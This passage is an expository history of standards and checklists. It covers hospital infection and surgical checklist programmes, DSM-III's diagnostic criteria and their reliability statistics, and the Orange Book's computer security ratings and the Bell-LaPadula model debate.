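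The project eventually involved 103 units. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 2.3 after three months and 1.4 after eighteen. A catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day, so a unit with ten lines always in use would have gone from about eight infections every hundred days to one or two.

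The fall in the median rate, from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero, is weaker evidence, although it sounds better. At the old median rate, a unit with 300 catheter-days in three months would average 0.81 infections over that period. Its chance of having none would be e^(−0.81), or about 44 percent, so many small units would have reported zero without improving.

Hospitals reported their own infections, and the original study had no comparison group, but later research makes it likely that the improvement was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of 95 participating hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell further among the participants, though deaths within 30 days did not. The paper also cites a randomized trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general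 trend.

*Explaining Michigan*, which three social scientists wrote with two of the programme's leaders, rejects the idea, popular with newspapers, that a simple checklist had done this. A nurse watched each insertion and was supposed to stop a doctor who skipped a step. This reversed the usual order of authority, and some nurses said they did not want their "heads bitten off". The leaders told nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever called, but some threatened to, with great effect. Several doctors phoned to complain that the programme was stirring up a revolution among the nurses.

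The project included much more than the checklist. As many as five hundred people attended its workshops, where they heard about Josie King, an eighteen-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Each unit could compare its monthly infection rate with those of the other units. When a unit failed to send its data, the project's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive. Units also wrote their own versions of the checklist, as long as they kept the main steps. Dixon-Woods and colleagues put this explanation together afterwards, largely from the leaders' own experience, so we cannot tell from it which parts mattered most.

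England then tried to copy the result. More than 200 intensive care units joined a programme called *Matching Michigan* between 2009 and 2011, and the adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4. But units joined in stages, and those still waiting to join improved just as fast as those already taking part. The government had been promoting much the same steps since 2007. Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied 17 participating units and found that one had transformed its practices, five had stepped up existing efforts and eleven had changed little. Many staff saw the programme as another order imposed from above.

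English units therefore reached Michigan's infection rate without much of the community that supposedly explained Michigan's success. The most likely explanation is that the five steps prevent infections and that hospitals can get staff to follow them in more than one way, though a printed list alone is seldom enough.

### One definition, many counts

The English programme gave every unit the same written definitions of an infection. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) spent about 855 hours observing 17 units and interviewed 93 people to see how staff used the definitions. They found that units differed in which patients they included, how they collected data and when they sent blood to the laboratory. They saw little sign of cheating and called the variation "largely artless rather than artful".

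Infections were hard to count partly because there were two standards of proof. For a *catheter-associated* infection, staff needed one positive sample and a doctor's judgment that the catheter was the source, as Dixon-Woods (2013) explains in *What counts?* For a *catheter-related* infection, they needed two samples, one from the catheter and one from elsewhere in the body, both growing the same microbe. Many laboratories weren't equipped for the stricter test, so most reports relied on a doctor's judgment. Doctors also differed in how many samples they sent, and those who send fewer will find fewer infections.

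Small choices about whom to count could change a unit's rate too. Some units left out low-risk patients who had a catheter for only a few hours after heart surgery. Suppose a unit has 5 infections in 2,500 catheter-days, a rate of 2.0 per 1,000. If 500 of those days belong to these patients and none of them were infected, leaving them out raises the rate to 2.5. Other units left out unusually complicated patients, which would tend to lower their rate.

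Regnault rejected mercury thermometers because two of them could give different readings in the same bath. Two hospitals can likewise report different infection counts for the same cases, so a league table may rank them by how they count rather than by how many infections they have. A fall in one unit's count is better evidence of improvement, provided that its staff keep counting the same way. The leaders of the Michigan project asked for infection specialists from outside the units to report the cases, whereas English units could choose their own method.

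Health officials in England responded in 2011 by setting up a programme to build a standardized national surveillance system, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*. But standard definitions have not removed the problem. The American guidance *Strategies to prevent central line-associated bloodstream infections in acute-care hospitals* (2022) warns that people who apply the US definitions to the same cases agree less often than expected.

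### Eight hospitals and a province

The WHO's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in 2009. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks.

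From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths and complications at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist and the three months after, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but chance could explain both changes.

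The Ontario study was large enough to rule out an effect like the one in the eight hospitals, where the death rate nearly halved, but not a smaller one. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds to a 3 percent increase. If the observed fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would justify the few minutes a checklist takes.

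Three months is also a short time for surgical teams to change how they work. Urbach and colleagues started counting three months after adoption, and got similar results with longer and shorter periods. This makes slow learning a less likely explanation, but does not rule out changes that take years.

Many people suspected that hospitals were ticking the boxes without doing the work, an example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. In an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape said he did not believe such figures. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a compulsory checklist for only 39 percent of operations. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a fully completed list were far less likely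 to die, but those with a partly completed one were not. Much of that difference is probably because teams skip the list when a patient is in immediate danger.

Urbach suggested that a checklist may work less well when a government imposes it than when staff want it, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. His data offer only limited support for this, because hospitals that adopted the checklist early, where staff were presumably keener, did no better than those that adopted it late.

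The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. Staff in the eight hospitals may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching them. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements over the same period. Ontario's study had the same weakness, but since surgery tends to get safer over time, this should have made the checklist look better than it was. Selective publication can also exaggerate the benefit. Complications fell significantly in six Ontario hospitals and rose significantly in three. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

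Later studies were better designed. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent and deaths from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, though the fall in deaths could have been due to chance. In South Carolina, Haynes and colleagues (2017) followed 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent over three years, while the rate in the state's other hospitals did not fall. Hospitals that complete a voluntary programme may be better run in other ways, so the checklist may not explain the whole decline.

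González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three linked the WHO checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in their results as critically low, and most of the underlying studies were observational. The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, though by less than the 2009 figures suggested. There is little evidence that ordering hospitals to report that they use it saves lives.

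### Agreed steps and disputed harms

Surgeons could agree that they should operate on the correct leg without a theory of patient safety. The trials test whether a checklist makes people carry out such steps, and whether patients then do better. They can't establish which harms patient safety should cover. For example, they can't settle whether it covers an unnecessary operation in which the team completed all 19 checklist items correctly.

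Counts of deaths from medical error can leave out many missed diagnoses. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* cites an estimate that about 5 percent of deaths in US hospitals involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. Reviewers rarely find these cases in the records, because few hospitals perform many autopsies. Drug errors and pressure sores are common and can be miserable for patients, but a count of deaths mostly misses them because they seldom kill.

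Another problem with adding up the deaths attributed to each kind of harm is that some patients are counted several times, because one patient may suffer a missed diagnosis, a drug error and an infection before dying. Shojania and Dixon-Woods also complain that advocates keep widening the definition of a death from medical error, which makes it impossible to tell whether hospitals are improving. Hospitals could avoid much of this by counting each kind of harm separately, without deciding which kinds count as "safety". Psychiatrists could not put off the question of definition so easily, because their checklists had to say what counted as an illness.

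Even a narrow and useful measure can draw attention away from problems it doesn't count. *Classifying pediatric central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Monteon, Harik and colleagues, 2025) reports that US hospitals concentrate on preventing infections that meet the official central-line definition and give fewer resources to other blood infections. Doctors in Houston have complained that the definition is also too broad. *National Healthcare Safety Network… we need to talk…* (Ellsworth, Ostrosky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it increasingly counts infections with other causes as central-line infections. A hospital can therefore follow all five steps and still record an infection that more careful handling of its lines would not have prevented.

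## Psychiatric diagnosis by checklist: DSM-III

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists mental disorders and the rules for diagnosing them. The manual is not a safety standard, but with its third edition, DSM-III (1980), psychiatry adopted checklists because psychiatrists could not agree on what they were describing. In the 1960s they disagreed about what depression was, what caused it, and whether naming it helped the patient, whereas surgeons all know what it means to operate on the wrong leg.

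### Two doctors, two diagnoses

By the mid-1950s psychoanalysts ran nearly every psychiatry department in the United States. They looked for the causes of symptoms in the patient's unconscious, and many thought that a conventional diagnosis could do harm. Researchers who wanted to test treatments, including the new psychiatric drugs, needed groups of similar patients. At a 1953 APA conference on evaluating treatments, participants concluded that they could not judge whether any treatment worked, because they had no standard criteria for diagnosis or recovery. A 1962 change to American drug law required prescription drugs to treat specific diseases, according to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*.

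A patient's diagnosis often depended on the doctor. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward, Mendelson and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients. The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54 percent of cases, a higher rate than in earlier comparable studies. Even when both psychiatrists said they were certain, they disagreed on one patient in five.

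Diagnosis also differed between countries, and in the 1970s schizophrenia seemed twice as common in the United States as in Britain. Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, explains that American psychiatrists used the word for both short and lasting illnesses, while British psychiatrists used it only for lasting ones. By then the difference mattered for treatment, because lithium helps people with bipolar disorder but not people with schizophrenia. An American with bipolar disorder who was misdiagnosed with schizophrenia might never have received lithium.

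### From St. Louis to the manual

A small group at Washington University in St. Louis wanted diagnosis to rest on evidence. John Feighner, a junior doctor there, proposed a review of the research. He and five colleagues met over about nine months and used the review to write explicit criteria for some fifteen disorders, which they published in 1972. The *Feighner criteria* stated which symptoms a patient had to have for a diagnosis, and often how many and for how long.

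Feighner's group adapted their criteria for depression from a 1957 list by Cassidy and colleagues, which required six of ten symptoms. When Cassidy was asked years later how he had chosen six, he replied, "It sounded about right." Feighner's group dropped constipation because most constipated people are not depressed, added guilt, and required five of eight symptoms. They do not seem to have tested that threshold or the six months of illness they required for schizophrenia, though they said all the criteria were tentative. Warner's first requirements for aircraft handling also included numbers based on little evidence, but NACA began testing those within two years.

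Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist in New York, then revised and extended the list with the psychologist Jean Endicott and Eli Robins, one of the St. Louis group. They published the result in 1975 as the *Research Diagnostic Criteria*. Spitzer recalled in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* that psychiatrists agreed with each other considerably more often when they used it. He later led the work on DSM-III and persuaded its task force to write explicit criteria for nearly all of the manual's 200-plus disorders. One member objected that such criteria belonged only in research.

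The task force also set aside theories of cause. *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM* (Tsou, 2016) describes this as a switch from a theoretical system to a purely descriptive one. In Sunstein's terms, it was an incompletely theorized agreement. A psychoanalyst who blamed a patient's childhood and a pharmacologist who blamed brain chemistry could count the same symptoms and make the same diagnosis. The St. Louis group had covered only disorders they believed research had validated, but DSM-III applied the group's format to many more. Hyman thinks the science of the time could not support so many narrow categories.

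### Five symptoms out of nine

In the form that later editions use, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of these nine symptoms over the same two weeks:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a marked change in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. agitation, or slowed movement
6. tiredness
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
8. trouble concentrating
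9. thoughts of death or suicide

At least one of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause significant distress or get in the way of the patient's life.

There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine symptoms, but 29 of them include neither of the first two, so 227 qualify for a diagnosis of major depression. Two patients with five symptoms each must share at least one, because the list has only nine. Hyman points out that they need not share more than one. For example, a patient with symptoms 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 and a patient with symptoms 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 share only item 4. That item covers both insomnia and oversleeping, so if one patient can't sleep and the other sleeps too much, they have no actual symptom in common.

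This is an extreme case. If every permitted set of exactly five symptoms were equally common, only about 4 percent of pairs of patients would overlap so little. Still, a researcher who tests a drug on "patients with major depression" may be testing it on people with quite different problems.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

*Reliability* means that two clinicians who examine the same patient reach the same diagnosis. Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, defined *validity* as a system's usefulness for its purposes, which include communication and treatment. Hyman's definition is stricter and requires that patients with the same diagnosis share an underlying cause or disease process. A diagnosis can meet the first definition of validity without meeting the second. For example, "major depression" may help a doctor decide whether to offer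 an antidepressant even if it covers five different illnesses.

A reliable diagnosis may not be valid in the strict sense. Regier and colleagues (2013) give the example of fever in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. Two nurses with thermometers will agree that a patient has a fever, but flu, malaria and an infected wound can all cause one. Spitzer and Fleiss argued, however, that "an unreliable system must be invalid". This was the argument for working on reliability first, and it is a good one, because a diagnosis that depends on which doctor was on duty can't provide much information about the patient.

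Simple percentages exaggerate reliability, because two doctors who were guessing would sometimes agree. Psychiatric researchers therefore use a statistic called *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors each see the same 100 patients and each diagnose depression in 30 of them:

| | Doctor B: depressed | Doctor B: not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: depressed | 15 | 15 | 30 |
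| Doctor A: not depressed | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree about 15 + 55 = 70 patients. If each had picked 30 patients at random, they would both have said "depressed" for about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent and "not depressed" for about 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent, so they would have agreed about 58 percent by luck. With p for the actual agreement and c for the agreement expected by chance,

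κ = (p − c)/(1 − c) = (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29.

Kappa is 1 when the doctors always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance, as the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains. Doctor B confirmed only half of Doctor A's cases of depression, even though the two agreed 70 percent of the time.

### What the field trials found

Before publishing DSM-III, Spitzer's team had clinicians test its criteria on patients. Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979), in *DSM-III field trials*, reported results for 281 adults. For the main group of disorders, which excluded personality disorders, the overall kappa was 0.78 when two clinicians took part in the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. The second figure is more informative because a patient may tell two doctors different things. If the doctors in the table had reached a kappa of 0.66, they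 would have agreed on about 23 of their 30 cases instead of 15.

The trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, were less encouraging. At eleven American and Canadian centres, Regier and colleagues randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient separately without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a precise estimate, five had kappas between 0.60 and 0.79, nine between 0.40 and 0.59, six between 0.20 and 0.39, and three below 0.20. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) scored 0.67 and schizophrenia 0.46. Major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, scored 0.28, about the same as the doctors in the table.

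Earlier trials probably made agreement look easier than it is in an ordinary clinic, so the low score for depression in the fifth edition's trials does not show that psychiatrists had become worse at diagnosis. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians chose which patients to include, and Spitzer's team trusted them to work independently and to report every result. Both practices tend to raise kappa. Many of the samples were also tiny, and all four of the perfect scores came from three patients or fewer. For the fourth edition, researchers often had two clinicians watch a video of the same interview. New wording cannot explain the low score, because the criteria for depression did not change between the fourth and fifth editions.

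Overlapping illnesses explain part of the low score. In Houston, most patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol problems or generalized anxiety had more than one of the four. If one clinician records all four and another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, they agree only about PTSD. Agreement also varied between sites using the same criteria. Bipolar I disorder scored 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. As with the infection counts in English hospitals, people applied the same written definition differently.

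People also disagreed about how much reliability was enough. Before the results came out, Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who worked on the DSM-5 trials, wrote that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be "acceptable". Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, called this a step backward, since researchers had long regarded anything under 0.4 as poor. Kraemer's side replied that they had meant such scores might be acceptable for uncommon disorders, where a little random error can hide a weak signal. That is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the result for depression, which affected an estimated 19 to 37 percent of patients at the four adult sites that tested it. Spitzer's side had counted a kappa above 0.7 as good agreement in 1979, and their own 0.66 fell short of that, though it would be "very good" on the DSM-5 scale.

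### What the criteria made possible

The best evidence that DSM-III helped comes from outside the field trials. After DSM-III limited schizophrenia to illnesses lasting at least six months, the gap between American and British rates of diagnosis disappeared. Hyman adds that some patients stood to benefit when their diagnosis changed from acute schizophrenia to bipolar disorder, because their doctors might now try lithium.

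DSM-III gave researchers a shared set of written criteria for diagnosis. Someone in Iowa could repeat a study from New York on patients who met the same criteria, and researchers running a drug trial could specify which patients they had treated. According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, the Research Diagnostic Criteria had already made possible the first population survey that classified people by specified criteria. Before such criteria existed, a survey might have found more depression in one city than in another only because doctors in the two cities diagnosed it differently.

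However, agreement between countries does not show that they have agreed on the right definition. Hyman notes that no evidence favoured six months over any other cutoff for schizophrenia. The World Health Organization's tenth classification of diseases required only one month of symptoms, so someone who had been ill for three months could be diagnosed with schizophrenia under its criteria but not under the DSM's. The precise number made agreement easier, but it also made the boundary look like an empirical finding. Requiring "chronic" symptoms would have been vaguer but would have better reflected how little anyone knew.

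### Labels that people took for things

*Reification* means treating a label that people made for convenience as a thing that exists on its own. Someone reifies depression by saying that a man feels sad, tired and guilty because he has major depression, when the manual defines major depression as a set of such symptoms. The diagnosis may be correct, but it does not yet explain why he has those symptoms.

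Hyman saw the problem first-hand as director of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main US funder of psychiatric research, from 1996 to 2001. Most researchers, he writes, knew that the DSM categories were provisional. But the panels that judged grant applications almost always required them, and so did journals, which created what Hyman called an "epistemic prison". Research groups looking for genes often collected only enough information to make a DSM diagnosis, so they could not later sort their patients in another way. Even scientists who bred mice as models of mental illness had to show how closely the mice matched a DSM disorder.

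Many people with schizophrenia cannot hold down a job because of poor working memory and related problems, even when drugs control their hallucinations. The DSM-IV criteria did not mention these problems. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, took the manual as the consensus of the field and held that it could not, on its own, recognize these problems as a target for new drugs. The agency, the NIMH, universities and drug companies held a series of special meetings to create a way around this. So people could correct the system, but only with a great deal of effort by the NIMH, a powerful institute.

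Insurers relied on DSM diagnoses to decide whom to reimburse, and trainees memorized the criteria for their exams. Each group had a reason to use the categories because the others did, which is the kind of lock-in that Arthur described. The manual's introduction warned readers not to assume that a listed condition met legal definitions of mental illness. Hyman doubts that such cautions do much good, if anyone reads them.

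Hyman himself insists that the major categories describe something real. Doctors find similar patterns of schizophrenia and autism in many countries, and a sibling of someone with schizophrenia has about nine times the usual risk of developing it. The problem is mostly with the boundaries. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and autism share some of their genetic risks, and the symptoms of depression vary continuously through the population, with no natural gap between the ill and the well.

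The St. Louis psychiatrists had expected research to make those boundaries clearer. In 1970 Robins and his colleague Samuel Guze proposed checking each diagnosis against symptoms, laboratory studies, its boundaries with other disorders, the later course of the illness and family history. They expected the definitions to converge on real disorders as evidence accumulated. Their plan was a form of epistemic iteration, much like the one that worked for the thermometer. But Regnault could stop using mercury when it failed his test, while psychiatrists whose findings cut across the DSM categories still had to use those categories to get their next grant.

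### Attempts to get out

In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared, the NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, announced that the institute would steer its research away from DSM categories because they lacked validity. But the following month, Insel and the APA's incoming president said jointly that the manual was still among the best information available for diagnosing patients.

The institute's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), starts from functions such as the response to threat, the pursuit of rewards and working memory. A researcher might recruit everyone who comes to an anxiety clinic, whatever their diagnosis, and measure their response to threat with questionnaires, behavioural tests and brain scans. Other researchers have built HiTOP, a system that groups symptoms by how often they occur together and gives each patient scores instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis.

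RDoC has encouraged studies that look for biological groups cutting across the old categories, but psychiatrists still have no routine laboratory test for depression or schizophrenia. Psychiatric Times (2026) lists some candidates, including biological subtypes of psychosis, scores that add up many small genetic risks, and patterns of brain activity in depression. This modest record is some evidence against the strongest version of Hyman's charge, that the DSM was the main obstacle to progress. If it had been, progress should have sped up once the largest funder stopped insisting on DSM categories. More than a decade later, the difficulty of the biology seems at least as great an obstacle. Hyman partly allowed for this when he conceded that the genetic methods of the 1990s were inadequate whatever categories researchers used.

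Replacing categories with scores would not remove the need for judgment either. Hyman compares depression to high blood pressure, which doctors measure on a continuous scale. They set the threshold for treatment using studies of who later has a heart attack, and have revised it as new evidence came in. Even so, Hyman calls the final choice a matter of policy. To do the same for depression, psychiatrists would need to know which scores predict a bad outcome, and somebody would still have to decide how bad an outcome must be to justify treatment.

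The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a committee's proposal to combine several of these ideas in a four-part assessment. Clinicians would record the patient's circumstances and daily functioning, any relevant biological findings, a diagnosis that could be more or less specific, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. A doctor unsure which psychotic illness a patient has could then perhaps record a broad diagnosis instead of guessing at a narrow one. The committee also wants to rename the book the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, and by May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) was reporting the new name as settled. The name is somewhat premature, because there are still few findings to include in the biological part.

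The next edition will be an online "living document" with no fixed publication date, according to WBHM (2026), an Alabama public radio station. This should make errors easier to correct, but frequent changes would also make diagnoses harder to compare over time. If the threshold for depression dropped from five symptoms to four, many more people would immediately meet the criteria without feeling any worse, and researchers could no longer compare new patients directly with earlier ones.

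Putting the manual online also won't change who approves revisions. Aftab (2026), in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis*, argues that a manual supposedly based on expert consensus and practical need should be able to add a condition when experts agree it matters. His example is postpartum psychosis, a severe illness that can begin within days of giving birth. It still has no separate diagnosis in the manual, which he blames on a "convoluted bureaucratic contraption".

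## Computer security ratings: the Orange Book

Psychiatrists wrote the checklists in DSM-III because they could not agree on a theory. Computer security specialists working for the US Defense Department, by contrast, had a mathematical definition of a secure computer by the mid-1970s, and the department used it in a system of ratings in 1983. The ratings are therefore a test of Habli's view that a field needs an agreed definition before it can make fast progress.

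The problem arose in the late 1960s, when many people began to share one computer at once. Until then, the military had run secret jobs on machines in locked vaults. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried ordinary cargo and passengers, but it occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to handle both on one computer, even though some users had no security clearance. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that a committee of experts told the Pentagon that no existing technology could do this securely.

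The Air Force paid for research on such a computer, but in the late 1970s the Defense Department decided instead to rate commercial products, hoping that manufacturers would compete for good ratings. In 1981 it set up a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency. The center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in August 1983, and people called it the Orange Book because of the color of its cover.

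The Orange Book acknowledges that "security" had no single meaning. The revised edition (Department of Defense, 1985) notes that a federal glossary contained eleven separate definitions, and that a computer can only be secure "with respect to its enforcement of some specific policy". For most of the ratings, that policy was the military's rules for handling secret documents.

### A ladder of ratings

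Class D was for products that had failed an evaluation. Above it were six passing classes, each of which added to the requirements of the one below:

| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and can protect their files from one another |
| C2 | A log records what each person does, and the system clears storage before reusing it |
| B1 | Files and users carry secrecy labels, and the system enforces rules based on them |
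| B2 | The rules cover the whole system and follow a formal model, and the maker searches for hidden leaks |
| B3 | The part that enforces the rules is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | Formal mathematical methods show that the design fits the model |

On a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who else may open it. These controls are called *discretionary*, and they can't stop someone with permission to read a file from copying it and giving the copy away. Systems rated B1 or higher also have *mandatory* controls, which the file's owner can't override.

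An A1 system has the same features as a B3 system, but its maker had to give stronger evidence that they worked. The Department of Defense had good reason to require this, because testing can't cover every case, as the FAA also accepts for complex aircraft systems. For a C2 product, evaluators had to devise at least five attacks of their own and spend one to three months on testing. For A1, they had to devise at least 25 and spend three to six months. Withstanding 25 attacks is better evidence of security than withstanding five, but the system could still fail against another attack.

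From B2 upwards, makers also had to look for *covert channels*, which are ways for one program to signal to another without breaking any explicit rule. For example, a program that can read a secret file might fill the disk to signal a 1 and leave space to signal a 0. A program with no access to the file could then learn its contents by repeatedly checking whether the disk was full.

The Department of Defense considered a channel fast if it carried more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels slower than one bit per second acceptable in most settings. At one bit per second, a page of 2,000 characters takes about four and a half hours to leak, but a 56-bit encryption key, the American standard at the time, takes less than a minute. The Department openly accepted this compromise because closing the slower channels would also have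 slowed the computer for everyone.

### No reading up, no writing down

The rules for labels came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that did research for the Air Force. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) defined "security" and "compromise" precisely so that they could prove things about them. They developed their model further over the next few years.

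The main levels are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which we can number from 0 to 3. If u is the user's level and f is the file's, the user may

read the file only if u ≥ f, and

write to the file only if u ≤ f.

Offices already applied the first rule to secret papers. The second is less obvious, because it stops a general working at the Secret level from writing an unclassified memo. Bell and LaPadula included it because people run programs they did not write. If the general plays a game that contains hidden instructions to copy files, the game can read whatever the general can, but the second rule prevents it from putting the copies where uncleared people could open them. A third rule requires that the user also be on a list of people allowed to use the file.

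Bell and LaPadula applied these rules to the *state* of a computer, a snapshot of its labels, its lists and who currently has access to what. A state is secure if every access in it obeys all three rules. Under their Basic Security Theorem, if a computer starts in a secure state, and every step it can take from a secure state leads to another secure state, it will always be in a secure state. The proof is that the first state is secure, so the second is, so the third is, and so on.

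John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory argued in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) that the theorem was too obvious to be useful. He reversed the rule about writing, so that users could copy secrets into unclassified files, with the *Washington Post* as his example, and he could still prove the same theorem. It guarantees that a computer keeps any property that all its steps preserve, whether or not that property has anything to do with security.

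### System Z

Defenders of the model could answer that nobody had proposed the reversed rule. McLean's next example, in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), kept Bell and LaPadula's own rules. It was an imaginary computer called System Z that can take only one kind of step. When anyone asks for access to anything, System Z lowers every label to the bottom level, adds the necessary permission to the list and grants the request.

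Suppose System Z holds one file, a list of patrol routes marked Secret, and has one user, a clerk with no clearance. The clerk asks to read the file.

| | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the file | Secret (2) | Unclassified (0) |
| Clerk's level | Unclassified (0) | Unclassified (0) |
| Clerk on the file's list? | No | Yes |
| Clerk's access | None | Reading |
| Secure state? | Yes | Yes |

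The first state is secure because nobody has access to anything. In the second, the clerk and the file are both at level 0, and since 0 ≥ 0, the clerk may read the file. Every later state is secure for the same reason, and the theorem holds. But the clerk now knows the patrol routes, which are as useful to an enemy as they were before System Z changed the file's label.

McLean concluded that a definition of security has to restrict the steps between states as well as the states. He wrote one that did, but admitted that it was still too lax about labels, because it allowed someone to lower a file's label while nobody was using the file, which could let uncleared people open it afterwards. He also had no independent definition to check the new one against. He suggested that security might be several concepts with only a family resemblance, and that researchers should define the one they needed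 for each application.

Some specialists dismissed System Z as "stupid" and "bizarre", according to *The Foundations of Computer Security* (Good, 1986). Donald Good, whose group in Texas proved that programs met their requirements, thought this missed the point, because the fault lay in the criteria that System Z had passed. He also complained that the Computer Security Center had asked young graduates to certify products before they had an adequate foundation for doing so. People might then trust a product too much because it was certified.

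Bell replied the following year in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988). Bell agreed that System Z met the definition but denied that this exposed a flaw, because models leave things out on purpose, as Newton's model of the solar system leaves out nuclear forces. Bell and LaPadula had picked three parts of the everyday idea of security, and Bell called the result "defined-security" to distinguish it from "intuitive-security". Anyone who disliked System Z could add a rule that labels never change, which the first report had included. McLean had already objected that the later version of the model lacked this rule and that one of its example rules broke it. Banning all label changes would also have been impractical, since governments declassify documents.

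Bell's best argument was that System Z's step is sometimes what a customer wants. Soldiers scouting ahead of an army might carry a computer that has to destroy its secrets if the enemy is about to capture it. The computer would overwrite every file and then relabel the empty files as unclassified. A rule that prohibited System Z would also prohibit this computer.

This shows that lowering every label is not always wrong, but it also supports McLean. The scouts' computer is safe because it erases the files first, and Bell acknowledged that the erasure does not appear in the model. A computer that relabelled the files without erasing them would look the same in the model but give the enemy their contents. To tell the two apart, someone has to check whether the files still contain secrets.

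McLean's criticism applies more to the Orange Book than to the original model. The Department of Defense stated that the rule about writing was "sufficient to prevent the compromise of information" by programs like the general's game, and System Z is a counterexample. However, the department also required that nobody be able to change labels arbitrarily, so a sensible evaluator would have rejected System Z. McLean did not identify any approved product that behaved like System Z. He worried that a product could satisfy the definition and still have a flaw that was as serious but harder to see.

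The center's later guidance, *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (NCSC, 1992), lists showing that a model is consistent and correct as a separate step from showing that it is relevant.

### Secret records and correct records

Even a flawless definition of secrecy would have left out much of what businesses needed. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses usually cared more about keeping their records correct than about keeping them secret. A company would, for example, worry more about its own staff falsifying its accounts than about rivals seeing them.

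Clark and Wilson took two principles from accounting. One is that people should change important data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a payment that leaves one account has to appear in another. The other, *separation of duty*, divides a task among several people. One employee orders goods, a second signs for the delivery, and a third pays the bill only if the order, delivery and invoice match. An employee then needs accomplices to make the company pay for goods that never arrive.

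To enforce this, a computer has to control which person may use which program on which data. In the Bell–LaPadula model, it controls only which person may read or write which file. Clark and Wilson did not think a computer could do this alone, because somebody still has to certify that the approved programs are correct and that the duties are properly divided.

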